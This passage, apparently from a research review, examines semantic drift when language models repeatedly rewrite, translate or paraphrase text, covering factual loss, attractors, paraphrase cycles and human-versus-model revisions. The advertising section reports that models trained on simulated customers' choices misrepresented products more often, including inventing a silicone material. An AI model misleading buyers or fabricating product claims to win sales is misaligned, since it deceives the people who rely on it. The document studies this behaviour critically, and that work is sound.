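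The evidence that mixing models adds distortion is weaker. With Thai as the bridge language, the average change for Llama and Mistral together was −0.035, which falls between the figures for each model alone. With French it was −0.007, the same as for Mistral alone, although Mohamed and colleagues report that the pair did worse across their measures. In these results, a mixed chain mostly behaves like a chain with a weaker model in it.

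Chains with several languages lost nearly all their factual accuracy early on. By the tenth iteration, FActScore had fallen to 0.063 in the basic version with French and Thai, 0.075 with Gemma added, and 0.054 with Chinese and German added. By the hundredth, all three had reached 0.04. Adding Gemma slowed the loss slightly, contrary to the hypothesis that greater complexity always speeds it up, and Mohamed and colleagues credit the model's larger size. Adding Chinese and German raised the number of translations per iteration from three to five, so by the tenth iteration those texts had been translated 50 times, compared with 30 in the basic version. The extra translations could explain the faster loss without any special effect of language variety.

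### Rephrasing within English

Translation can lose information for reasons that don't apply to paraphrase within one language. Thai verbs, for instance, do not change form for tense, so a translation into Thai may leave the time of an event unclear, and the next model has to guess it. A model that rephrases an English sentence in English can keep the tense.

Mohamed and colleagues tested rephrasing separately, on only 30 news documents. They had models rephrase each text 100 times while preserving all of its meaning, using Llama, Mistral and Gemma each alone, then Llama and Mistral in one chain, then all three. The measures of wording fell quickly, but rephrasing is supposed to change the wording, so that drop is weak evidence of lost meaning. FActScore fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth iteration. It fell least with Llama alone and most with all three models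 together, so adding Gemma did not help here as it had in translation.

This is better evidence for the view than the translation results are, at least for ordinary rewriting. But it comes from a small sample and from models with seven to nine billion parameters, far weaker than current systems. Mohamed and colleagues also found that lower randomness and stricter instructions reduced the loss in translation.

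### When drift and hallucination rise together

*Hallucination Cascade* examines whether false claims grow or shrink as several agents work on an answer. In its main experiment, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half of the 500 runs used two agents and half used three. Each agent saw the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written, so these were not strictly rewriting chains, and an agent could recover a claim the previous one had dropped.

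The researchers split each answer into claims and calculated a hallucination score by combining two estimates of how many were unsupported, one from comparison with reference facts and the other from a model judge. In the three-agent runs, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Between one answer and the next, the agents corrected 35.2 per cent of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4 per cent and deleted 11.4 per cent, so some of the improvement came from removing claims.

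Part of the fall also reflects which model wrote last. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first answers, and Llama's is identical to the average for third answers, so the models evidently always wrote in the same order. In a separate test of all six orders, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even 0.338 is below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first, which suggests that revision did help.

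Answers with more semantic drift also had higher hallucination scores, which is the more important result for the noisy-channel view. Drift here means departure from the prompt and its factual content, since there is no source document. *Hallucination Cascade* calls drift "a major driver" of hallucination, but a correlation cannot establish that. Hallucination could instead cause drift, because an invented claim moves an answer away from the prompt. Difficult topics could also raise both scores. The average scores for the ten topics have a correlation of about 0.59, so differences between topics could produce at least some of the trend.

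A direct test would keep the topic, the models and their order fixed, and give the next agent one of two earlier answers. Both would contain only true claims, but one would have drifted from the question. If the agent made more false claims after reading that one, drift would be a cause. The study's design includes planted false claims, but these vary hallucination, not drift.

The study also proposes a formula in which each agent removes a share of the remaining information equal to its hallucination score. The formula has the same form as the equal-risk model and is an assumption, not a finding. With the average scores from the main experiment, it would leave about 27 per cent of the information after three agents, but more than three quarters of the final content was still accurate.

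### Why some curves flatten

Some long chains of rewrites stop getting worse, which they should not do if every rewrite adds error. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings up to five times and recorded how many versions expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the change came with the first paraphrase. After that the share barely moved, except in medical text, where it kept rising. Geng and colleagues found that models which always choose the most probable next word often end up repeating the same versions in a loop. One alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and could have continued indefinitely without losing anything more.

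People who hold this view can reply that a curve may flatten because almost nothing is left to lose, as in the translation chains that ended at 0.04. It may also flatten because of how researchers count changes. Belem and colleagues count a sentence as changed or unchanged, so once a rewrite has made a claim sound too certain, later rewrites can make it sound even more certain without affecting the total.

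The best reply is that some claims are more fragile than others. Suppose that half of the claims in a text never change and the other half each have a 10 per cent risk of being lost at every rewrite. Then 95 per cent survive the first rewrite, 67 per cent survive ten, and the share never falls below half. Losses slow because the fragile claims disappear first, even though the risk to each claim stays constant and no lost claim is restored. The results of Laban and colleagues are consistent with this. Losses slowed over the ten round trips, but all 19 models had lower scores after the tenth than after the fifth.

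But repair could produce the same curve. If each claim present had a 5 per cent risk of being lost at each hop, and each missing claim had a 5 per cent chance of returning, 95 per cent would again be present after one hop and 67 per cent after ten, and the share would never fall below half. Distinguishing the two processes requires a record of individual claims, but most studies of long chains report averages.

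Anyone who gives this reply must also give up the view that every rewrite adds error, because if the surviving claims are safe, later rewrites add little or no error. They can still say that a chain never regains information it has lost, but this is true of any chain in which each writer sees only the previous version, whether the text changes at every rewrite or stops changing after the first.

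## The view that a model's own habits decide where the text ends up

A second explanation of semantic drift is that each model tends to produce certain tones, lengths and turns of phrase whatever text it receives, and every rewrite moves the text closer to these habits. Researchers use the term "attractor" for a form or property that repeated rewriting moves texts towards, whatever their starting point. *Lost Before Translation* reports that texts with different degrees of certainty, emotion and balance converged on moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure.

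If a model's habits cause the drift, someone who knows the model should be able to predict its direction, which wouldn't be possible if the drift were random noise. The first few rewrites may also cause most of the drift, and the text may stop drifting once it matches the model's habits.

### A pull towards a preferred value

Suppose that a model's rewrites tend towards a reading difficulty of 12, measured in years of schooling, and that each hop covers a fixed fraction a of the remaining distance. Write x* for this preferred value and xₖ for the difficulty after k hops. Then

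xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + a(x* − xₖ),

and applying this step k times to a source of difficulty x₀ gives

xₖ = x* + (1 − a)ᵏ(x₀ − x*).

The table uses a = 0.5 and compares the result with steady accumulation, in which every hop adds the same amount of drift.

| Hop | Hard source | Easy source | Drift of the hard text | Drift under steady accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
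| 2 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.5 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 20 |

Rewriting makes the hard text easier and the easy text harder. Half of the total change in each text happens in the first rewrite, and 97 per cent happens within five. A researcher who looked only at the first rewrite could not tell the two kinds of drift apart.

Texts that approach one value from both above and below would be better evidence of an attractor than a curve that flattens. A flattening curve is not enough, because the equal-risk model also produces such a curve. That model is the attractor formula with a preferred value of zero.

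Repeated runs from a single source also help distinguish a pull from random drift. If each hop adds a random change with a standard deviation of 1 and nothing pulls the text back, the standard deviation between runs will reach about 7 after 50 hops. With the pull in the table, it levels off at about 1.2.

### Fifty hops with three instructions

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors with a form of the telephone game that researchers use to study human culture. They started with 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Six models, all now obsolete, processed each text in chains of 50 hops. Every model in a chain received one of three instructions:

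- **Rephrase** the text without modifying its meaning.
- **Take inspiration** from the text to create a new, original one.
- **Continue** the text.

Five runs of each combination produced 1,800 chains. After every hop, software measured the text's toxicity (the probability that it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length.

To find the attractors, Perez and colleagues plotted the value of each property after 50 hops against its value in the source and fitted a straight line:

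final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is the fraction of the difference between two sources that remains at the end. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, which is I / (1 − s). For example, suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity. A source at −0.5 would end at 0.1, and a source at 0.9 would end at 0.66. The attractor's position would be 0.5 and its strength 0.6.

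The strength describes the whole chain, so it is a poor guide to any single hop. If the pull were equally strong at every hop, a strength of 0.6 after 50 hops would mean that each hop covered only about 1.8 per cent of the remaining distance.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet. A chain that produced texts of random length, regardless of the source, would have a slope near zero and therefore a strength near 1, even though nothing pulled the texts towards any particular length. Evidence for an attractor therefore also depends on how tightly the final texts cluster. Toxicity meets this test because it quickly converged to a narrow peak around zero. Positivity in the two Llama 3 models is more doubtful, because their texts formed two separate peaks and a single straight line can place the attractor between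 them, where few texts end up.

The direction of the drift sometimes depended on the model. Chains of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 8B shortened the texts on average, while chains of GPT-4o mini or Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. The sources and instructions were identical, so this difference is good evidence that a model's habits affect the drift. When two models took part in one chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors for each model alone.

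Training probably helps set these positions. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The trained versions had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts, and a stronger pull towards low toxicity.

### Looser instructions and stronger attraction

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. The estimated gap between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42. Since the three tasks differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, Perez and colleagues also told Llama 3 8B to take inspiration from texts while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was again stronger with more freedom for every property except length, which an instruction to make minor changes does not really restrict.

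One of the sources was an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had accused him of lying and mocked his service. After GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, the text was a eulogy for a dear friend. After 50 rephrasings, the comment still mentioned the accusation and the remarks about Vietnam, but the insults had become a measured complaint about a lack of empathy. It also announced the end of a friendship, although the veteran had originally insisted that the recipient was not his friend.

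The strongest attractors in this experiment came from tasks that invited new content, and only the rephrasing task was rewriting in the ordinary sense. After 50 hops, the distribution of positivity in the rephrased texts looked much as it had at the start.

Whether drift happens early also depends on the instruction. In the two freer tasks, the texts' properties usually kept drifting after the first hop, while rephrasing produced fewer such changes. For one source in the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first hop, but by the ninth, Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. A single rewrite could therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model for a long chain.

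Some instructions prevent a text from settling at all. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran the same model in two loops, one that repeatedly paraphrased a text and one that repeatedly negated it. Embeddings of the paraphrases gathered in a stable region, but those of the negations did not. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether a loop settles. The comparison supports the view that the prompt matters, but both loops used the same model, so it cannot rule out differences between models.

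### Paraphrases that alternate

A chain can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English texts 15 times in a row. The main experiment used 1,000 sentences, and further tests used 300 paragraphs. They compared versions by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. In the later rounds, each version was more similar to the one from two rounds earlier than to the one just before it.

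Their example is a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh version, the filibuster was a "safeguard" that stopped 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, it was a "protection" against "overpowering". The ninth went back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated a periodicity score from the distance d between each version Tᵢ and the version two hops before it:

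τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), for i from 3 to 15.

A text that alternates perfectly between two versions scores 1, but so does a text that never changes. The score alone can't distinguish the two, but a comparison of neighbouring versions did show the alternation. Scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o mini at 0.83.

A two-step cycle makes sense for paraphrasing because the model has to change the wording, and the previous version is already a good paraphrase of the current one. Wang and colleagues expected the same cycle in any task whose output could lead back to its input. They found it in polishing, simplifying, switching between formal and informal style, and translating between English and Chinese. When they also showed the model the previous version and asked for a version that differed from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

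The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random for each hop, when they alternated between four models, and when they raised the randomness of the output almost to the point of nonsense. Some other changes weakened them:

| Change to the procedure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt that demands varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
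| Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each hop | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Choosing less probable paraphrases also weakened the cycles, but these versions preserved less of the original meaning, so more variety does not prevent drift. The models with the strongest cycles tended to stay closest in meaning to the source, as measured by embedding similarity. For most models, similarity fell at the first paraphrase and then changed little, which is the early drift this view predicts.

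The method favoured repetition because the researchers kept the most probable of the model's ten candidates at each hop. Geng and colleagues had seen loops when models always chose the most probable next word. They also ran GPT-4o mini for 500 hops with some randomness in its choice of words. In their three collections of texts, 66 to 76 per cent of the chains still produced at least one new sentence during the last 50 hops, and only 5 to 11 per cent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Each chain nevertheless kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. With whole paragraphs, exact repeats were rare, although individual sentences often recurred.

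Drift can also have a clear direction without settling. In another of their tests with some randomness, Qwen2.5 7B kept alternating between two versions of "We begin with a prologue", while Llama 3.1 8B kept lengthening the sentence. By the fiftieth hop, Llama's sentence described a prologue that offered essential background information, established the setting and laid a foundation for later events to unfold logically. The source supports none of these details, so the model's habit of explaining had produced fabrications.

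### Essays revised by people and by models

The experiments with chains compare models with each other, while *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human writers who revised the same texts. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked for several kinds of revision.

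They plotted an embedding of every draft in two dimensions, with an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were long and mostly parallel and ended in a part of the plot with no human essays.

The models also shared stylistic habits. Their general revisions contained 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives than the first drafts. The students usually changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

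The shared direction remained when the prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The researchers call this instruction "minimal", but it leaves the model free to replace every sentence. A prompt that asked for grammar edits had much smaller effects. With one of the two embedding systems, "minimal" revisions by GPT-5 mini and Gemini produced shifts of 0.24 to 0.35, compared with 0.051 and 0.039 for grammar edits. This fits the finding of Perez and colleagues that a narrower task weakens the attraction.

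Each model revised each draft only once, so the experiment shows how the text changed but not whether repeated revision would make it settle in a particular state. The models increased the share of positive words by 37 to 54 per cent and of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with *Lost Before Translation*'s finding of muted emotion. Both results could be true, since a calm essay can contain many words that a dictionary links to emotions, but together they do not show text moving towards a single end state.

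### What happened to the writers' opinions

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users.

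The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Light users' essays resembled those written without a model. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with weak opinions or little interest in the question may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. Heavy users also often had the model write from scratch, so a neutral essay may not have replaced any earlier, firmer claim.

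By contrast, Abdulhai and colleagues describe essays about self-driving cars moving towards support for the technology. They give examples but do not count how many essays changed sides. If both observations hold, the position a text ends up taking depends on the topic or on how much of the text the model writes, and models do not pull every argument towards neutrality.

### Stable style and unstable claims

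Most of this evidence concerns style, but claims can change while the style stays the same. Wang and colleagues print seven successive paraphrases of a paragraph that twice calls Australia the best country in the world. In the third, Australia is "often regarded as" the best, and from the fourth onwards it is only one of the best. The paragraph's tone and structure barely change.

This claim also seems to have settled, at a more moderate level of confidence, as *Lost Before Translation* would predict. The source also says that goods originally made all over the world are now made in Australia. The first paraphrase says only that products from around the world are available there, and no later paraphrase restored the claim about manufacturing. A habit may explain why the boast became weaker, but the model seems to have lost the manufacturing claim by misreading an awkward sentence.

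While editing a student's essay for grammar, Claude made a small change that reversed the student's reason and made the argument contradict itself. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude's version said that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages but America was still not ready, and it dropped "perhaps". Most of the words stayed the same, so the embedding of the whole essay might hardly change.

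### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

An embedding typically contains hundreds of numbers, and a plot can show only two. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essay revisions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of texts varies most. If the set includes many revisions by models, one of those directions probably separates human from model writing. The plot will then show nearly all of the models' shifts but leave out much of the students' movement. For example, a revision that moves 1 unit within the plot and 3 units in directions outside it has moved about 3.2 units but appears to have moved only 1.

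The plot for the user study has a different weakness. It uses t-SNE, which keeps similar texts close together but does not reliably preserve the distances between groups. The tight cluster of heavy users' essays is evidence that these essays resemble each other, but the gap between that cluster and the human essays is much weaker evidence of how far apart the two groups are.

The results for the essay revisions held across two embedding systems, so the shared direction is probably real, but its size relative to the human revisions is less certain. Measuring the angles between the arrows in the full embedding space would avoid the distortion. The average cosine of those angles would be close to 1 if the revisions all moved in the same direction and close to 0 if their directions were unrelated. This would still describe the text as a whole, not its individual claims.

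### Results that would separate habit from accumulation

Both views can explain a flattening curve, so a better test would compare two versions of a trial report, one saying that a device "may have" cut headache days and the other that it "certainly" did. Researchers could run each version through many chains of rewrites. If the model's habits decide the outcome, both sets of texts should end at the same level of certainty. If errors instead accumulate in no particular direction, the final versions should vary widely from run to run.

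Another test would be to change one part of a text after it has settled, then continue the chain. If there is an attractor, the text should move back towards it. The synonym experiment by Wang and colleagues is close to this test for wording, and the cycles barely weakened. For facts, the closest evidence is in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, where planted wrong values usually survived the later hops. A model's habits can restore a phrase it favours, but they don't explain why it would replace one plausible number with another. Accumulation may therefore explain errors in specific facts better than habits do, even if habits explain tone.

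Researchers would need a third test to show whether the pull towards a style also causes models to lose claims. They could present the same list of claims in two source texts, one in a person's style and one in the style on which the model's chains converge, and have the model rewrite each text once. If rewriting adds error regardless of style, the model should lose about as many claims from each text. If claims disappear because the model is replacing an unfamiliar style with its own, more of them should survive in the text already in that style.

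## The view that the writer's goal drives the distortion, with advertising as the test

An advertiser might call an ordinary processor "groundbreaking" to help sell a phone. On a third view of semantic drift, models likewise strengthen claims because a strong claim serves their task better than a careful one. A model may have instructions to persuade, or its developers may have trained it on texts that persuaded people.

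If the writer's goal causes the distortion, a single rewrite should be enough to distort a claim, and most of the changes should favour the product. Using fewer rewrites would help less than changing the instructions or the training. The three-agent advertising chain fits this pattern, since 56 of its 61 coded errors were omissions or exaggerations. But every run had the same goal, so there are no runs with a different goal to compare them with.

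### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the preferences of simulated customers. They used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic goods for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted each model to read a description and write a one-paragraph sales pitch that would encourage customers to buy while "staying true to the provided description". The models wrote each pitch directly from the original description, so repeated rewriting cannot explain any distortion.

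GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches, wrote thoughts about them and chose which product to buy. The customers did not see the original description, so an appealing invented claim could persuade them as easily as a true one.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other pitch. Training then makes the winning text more probable.
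- **Text feedback** does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. The aim is for the model to learn which parts of a pitch worked.

For one product, the quantities that training reduces are

rejection loss = −log P(winning pitch | description)

text-feedback loss = rejection loss − Σ log P(thoughts of customer i | description, both pitches),

where the sum runs over the 20 customers. Neither formula contains a term for accuracy. The only pressure towards it comes from the prompt and from whatever the model learned earlier.

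To find misrepresentation, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each pitch with its description. They asked it whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. This is a legal test, and a pitch could pass it while dropping qualifiers or adding vague praise.

Human annotators checked the probe on 20 pitches. It agreed with them on 18 and missed two cases of misrepresentation. Only ten of the pitches were acceptable, which is too few to rule out occasional false alarms. A probe that wrongly flagged one acceptable pitch in a hundred would still have a 90 per cent chance of flagging none of those ten. That error rate would matter because the probe flagged only about 1 to 4 per cent of pitches.

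### More sales and slightly more misrepresentation

El and Zou also repeated the training with a second set of customers, whom they described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The sales gain in the table is the trained model's percentage share of purchases when it competed with its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Customers | Model | Training | Sales gain | Misrepresentation before and after | Relative change |
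|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 3.99 | 1.17% → 1.27% | +8.5% |
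| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.75 | 1.17% → 1.24% | +6.0% |
| Demographics | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 8.82 | 2.44% → 2.70% | +10.7% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 7.09 | 2.44% → 3.58% | +46.7% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, which is the best support for the goal view in these results, but most of the rises are tiny in absolute terms. Llama's 14.0 per cent increase means that the probe flagged about 27 of 1,024 pitches instead of about 23. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the probe, it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches, 2.54 per cent, before training and after text feedback.

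The untrained models' results give a sense of how much the figures vary by chance. Before any training, Qwen's rate was 0.91 per cent in the first set of tests and 1.17 per cent in the second. This relative difference of 29 per cent is larger than five of the eight increases in the table.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama with the first set of customers, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 per cent and misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent.

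Bigger gains in sales did not bring bigger rises in misrepresentation. Qwen gained almost nothing with the first group of customers, yet its relative increases in misrepresentation there were among the largest. With the second group, it gained up to 7.75 points while misrepresentation barely changed. El and Zou acknowledge that the link is unclear for Qwen's sales. This may be because fine-tuning made the models a little less careful whatever they were learning. Training another copy on pitches chosen at random would test this.

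The misrepresentation that the probe detected is also too rare to explain the extra sales. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that Llama would otherwise have lost, its share of purchases would have risen by only 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from changes that the probe did not flag, such as better writing or bolder but lawful praise.

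Human buyers also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants chose the pitch from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty of the result.

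In another task in the paper, by contrast, the same incentive increased fabrication in one model and reduced it in the other. El and Zou trained the same models to write social media posts about news articles and rewarded the posts that simulated users liked. The probe checked directly for one kind of fabrication, numbers that did not appear in the article. Text feedback made both models more popular with the users, but it raised Qwen's rate of fabrication from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent and lowered Llama's from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

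### From no material to silicone

El and Zou illustrate the sales results with a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. The untrained model did not mention the case's material in its pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote that the case was "made from high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material". According to El and Zou, the product description does not mention silicone.

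These rewrites came from three versions of the model, each working from the same description, so the claim did not grow from one rewrite to the next. The silicone is a fabrication, though many watch cases are silicone and a model could guess correctly. "High-quality materials" is harder to classify because it is so vague that a buyer could hardly prove it wrong. El and Zou call it a grey area, and advertising law calls much of what falls there puffery.

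### Puffery and deception in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, published its test for deception in a policy statement. According to the FTC (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers.
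- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC (2016) repeated this test in a later enforcement statement.

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a US appeals court that described puffery as either a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it or a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. "High-quality materials" is close to the vague kind.

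Context can turn apparent puffery into deception. The FTC rejected a seller's defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, because the phrase gave consumers more reason to believe the advertisement's other, grossly exaggerated claims. In another case, the FTC found that advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that science had proved its superiority, although most of the advertisements never used the word "established". A rewrite that presents one small trial as clinical proof would therefore be hard to defend as puffery.

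"Silicone" is an express claim about the product, and the FTC presumes that such claims are material. If the watch case is hard plastic, the pitch is probably deceptive. If the case is silicone, the pitch is true but unfaithful to its source, and the seller still needs a reasonable basis for the claim because the FTC treats objective claims without one as deceptive. A model that has read only the description lacks the basis that someone would have from handling the product.

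Every type of drift can be legal or illegal. Most of the examples below use the Stellar X1, the smartphone from the advertising chain.

| Type of drift | Probably lawful | Probably deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaving out the number of processor cores | Recommending the phone to adventurers without the warning about pools and beaches |
| Exaggeration | Calling the processor "groundbreaking" | Promising a battery that lasts all day if ordinary use drains it by the afternoon |
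| Misrepresentation | Naming the wrong city as the home of the design team | Promising zoom "without losing quality" when the zoom is lossy |
| Fabrication | Saying that the phone was "made for dreamers" | Naming a material that the product does not contain |

Omissions are the hardest to judge. The FTC says an omission is deceptive when buyers need the missing information to avoid being misled by the rest of the advertisement or by the sale itself, but not merely because the information would help them. The warning about pools therefore matters more once the advertisement has recommended the phone for outdoor adventures.

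The legal test compares an advertisement with the product and with what buyers would believe, not with the source, so an exact copy of a false product description could still be deceptive. The law also permits puffery that the source doesn't support. A model whose goal is sales can add a lot of praise and drop many qualifiers without breaking Section 5. El and Zou's probe is based on that law, so it could miss most of the drift that the goal view predicts.

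### Property listings that kept the numbers right

Persuasive copy can also be accurate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Realtor*, built a system that writes listings for homes, and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes it in detail. The system works in three steps:

1. A trained model predicts which selling points the recorded attributes of a home support. A high floor and a southern exposure might support "bright rooms", for example.
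2. The system asks buyers what they value and favours the selling points that match.
3. It looks for features that are rare among similar homes, then gives GPT-4o the attributes and the chosen selling points and asks for a persuasive description.

About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market compared pairs of descriptions. They preferred the system's descriptions to listings by professional estate agents in 70 per cent of comparisons. Personalisation gave the system an advantage over the agents, but a version without it also received higher ratings than the agents' listings.

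Yang then checked whether the price, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms matched the records exactly, and used GPT-4o to score the faithfulness of the address and a list of highlights such as "lake views" from 0 to 10. The system was more faithful than the agents on the exact attributes and about as faithful on the address and highlights. Human annotators repeated the checks and ranked the writers in the same order on the exact attributes, but not on the address and highlights.

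This is good evidence that a goal of persuasion doesn't have to distort basic facts. The advantage over the agents is less impressive, because the agents lost points partly for rounding. One listing offered "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft", with the exact area in brackets. Yang accepts that it is debatable whether such phrases count as hallucinations. A model fine-tuned on the agents' listings also did worse on the exact attributes, perhaps because it had learned to round too.

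The checks also concentrate on facts that are hard for a seller to exaggerate. One of the system's descriptions praised an "expansive 876 sqft layout". The figure, about 81 square metres, can be correct while "expansive" makes the flat sound larger than it is. The score covers only the attributes that a description mentions, so omissions don't lower it. The model that picks the selling points matched its test labels only 69 per cent of the time. The system may therefore promote qualities that a home does not have, and a check of bedrooms and bathrooms would not catch this.

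*AI Realtor* and *Moloch's Bargain* are easier to reconcile if instructing a model to persuade differs from training it on what persuades. Wu and colleagues gave a capable model the facts and asked it to sell, without rewarding it for each sale. El and Zou's untrained models were in a similar position, and the probe flagged fewer than 3 per cent of their pitches. If a goal does distort facts, it may be more likely to do so through training on success, but even that is uncertain because the increases El and Zou found were small.

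### Advertising ideas made shorter and then longer

An advertisement can also lose its persuasive parts when a model rewrites it for another purpose. In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, shorten 1,045 ideas for advertisements. They asked for cuts of about 35, 70 and 95 per cent without specifying what to keep. The models shortened the original each time, so this part of the experiment was not a chain.

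In one advertising idea, people disguised as trees hide near parked cars and startle passers-by, to show that car sensors detect what drivers miss. The longest of the shortened versions kept the tree people and most of the story. The shortest was the single sentence "Car sensors detect what you can't see."

Keon and colleagues conclude that creative features disappear early while factual content remains. If so, a model does not automatically make advertising material more promotional, and its instructions can lead it to remove the promotion. But the evidence that facts last longer comes mainly from the car advertisement. For 25 other ideas, the researchers scored how well five kinds of phrases survived, from 0 to 1. In the shortest versions, emotional phrases scored 0.28, metaphors 0.33, brand details 0.61 and slogans 0.83. Plain product facts were not one of the five kinds, and slogans,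 which survived best, are meant to persuade.

In the second half of the experiment, the models expanded the shortest versions in three steps, each starting from the previous result. The instructions asked for imaginative detail. One original idea was a documentary series about guests at a wellness retreat. By the last step, the retreat was "an oasis hidden in an ancient forest", although the original had not mentioned a forest.

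The same models thus removed colourful details under one instruction and invented them under another, as we would expect if the writer's goal drives the distortion. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the expansions were also longer and came from a chain. The models no longer had the original, so they had to invent something to fill the space.

### Varying only the goal

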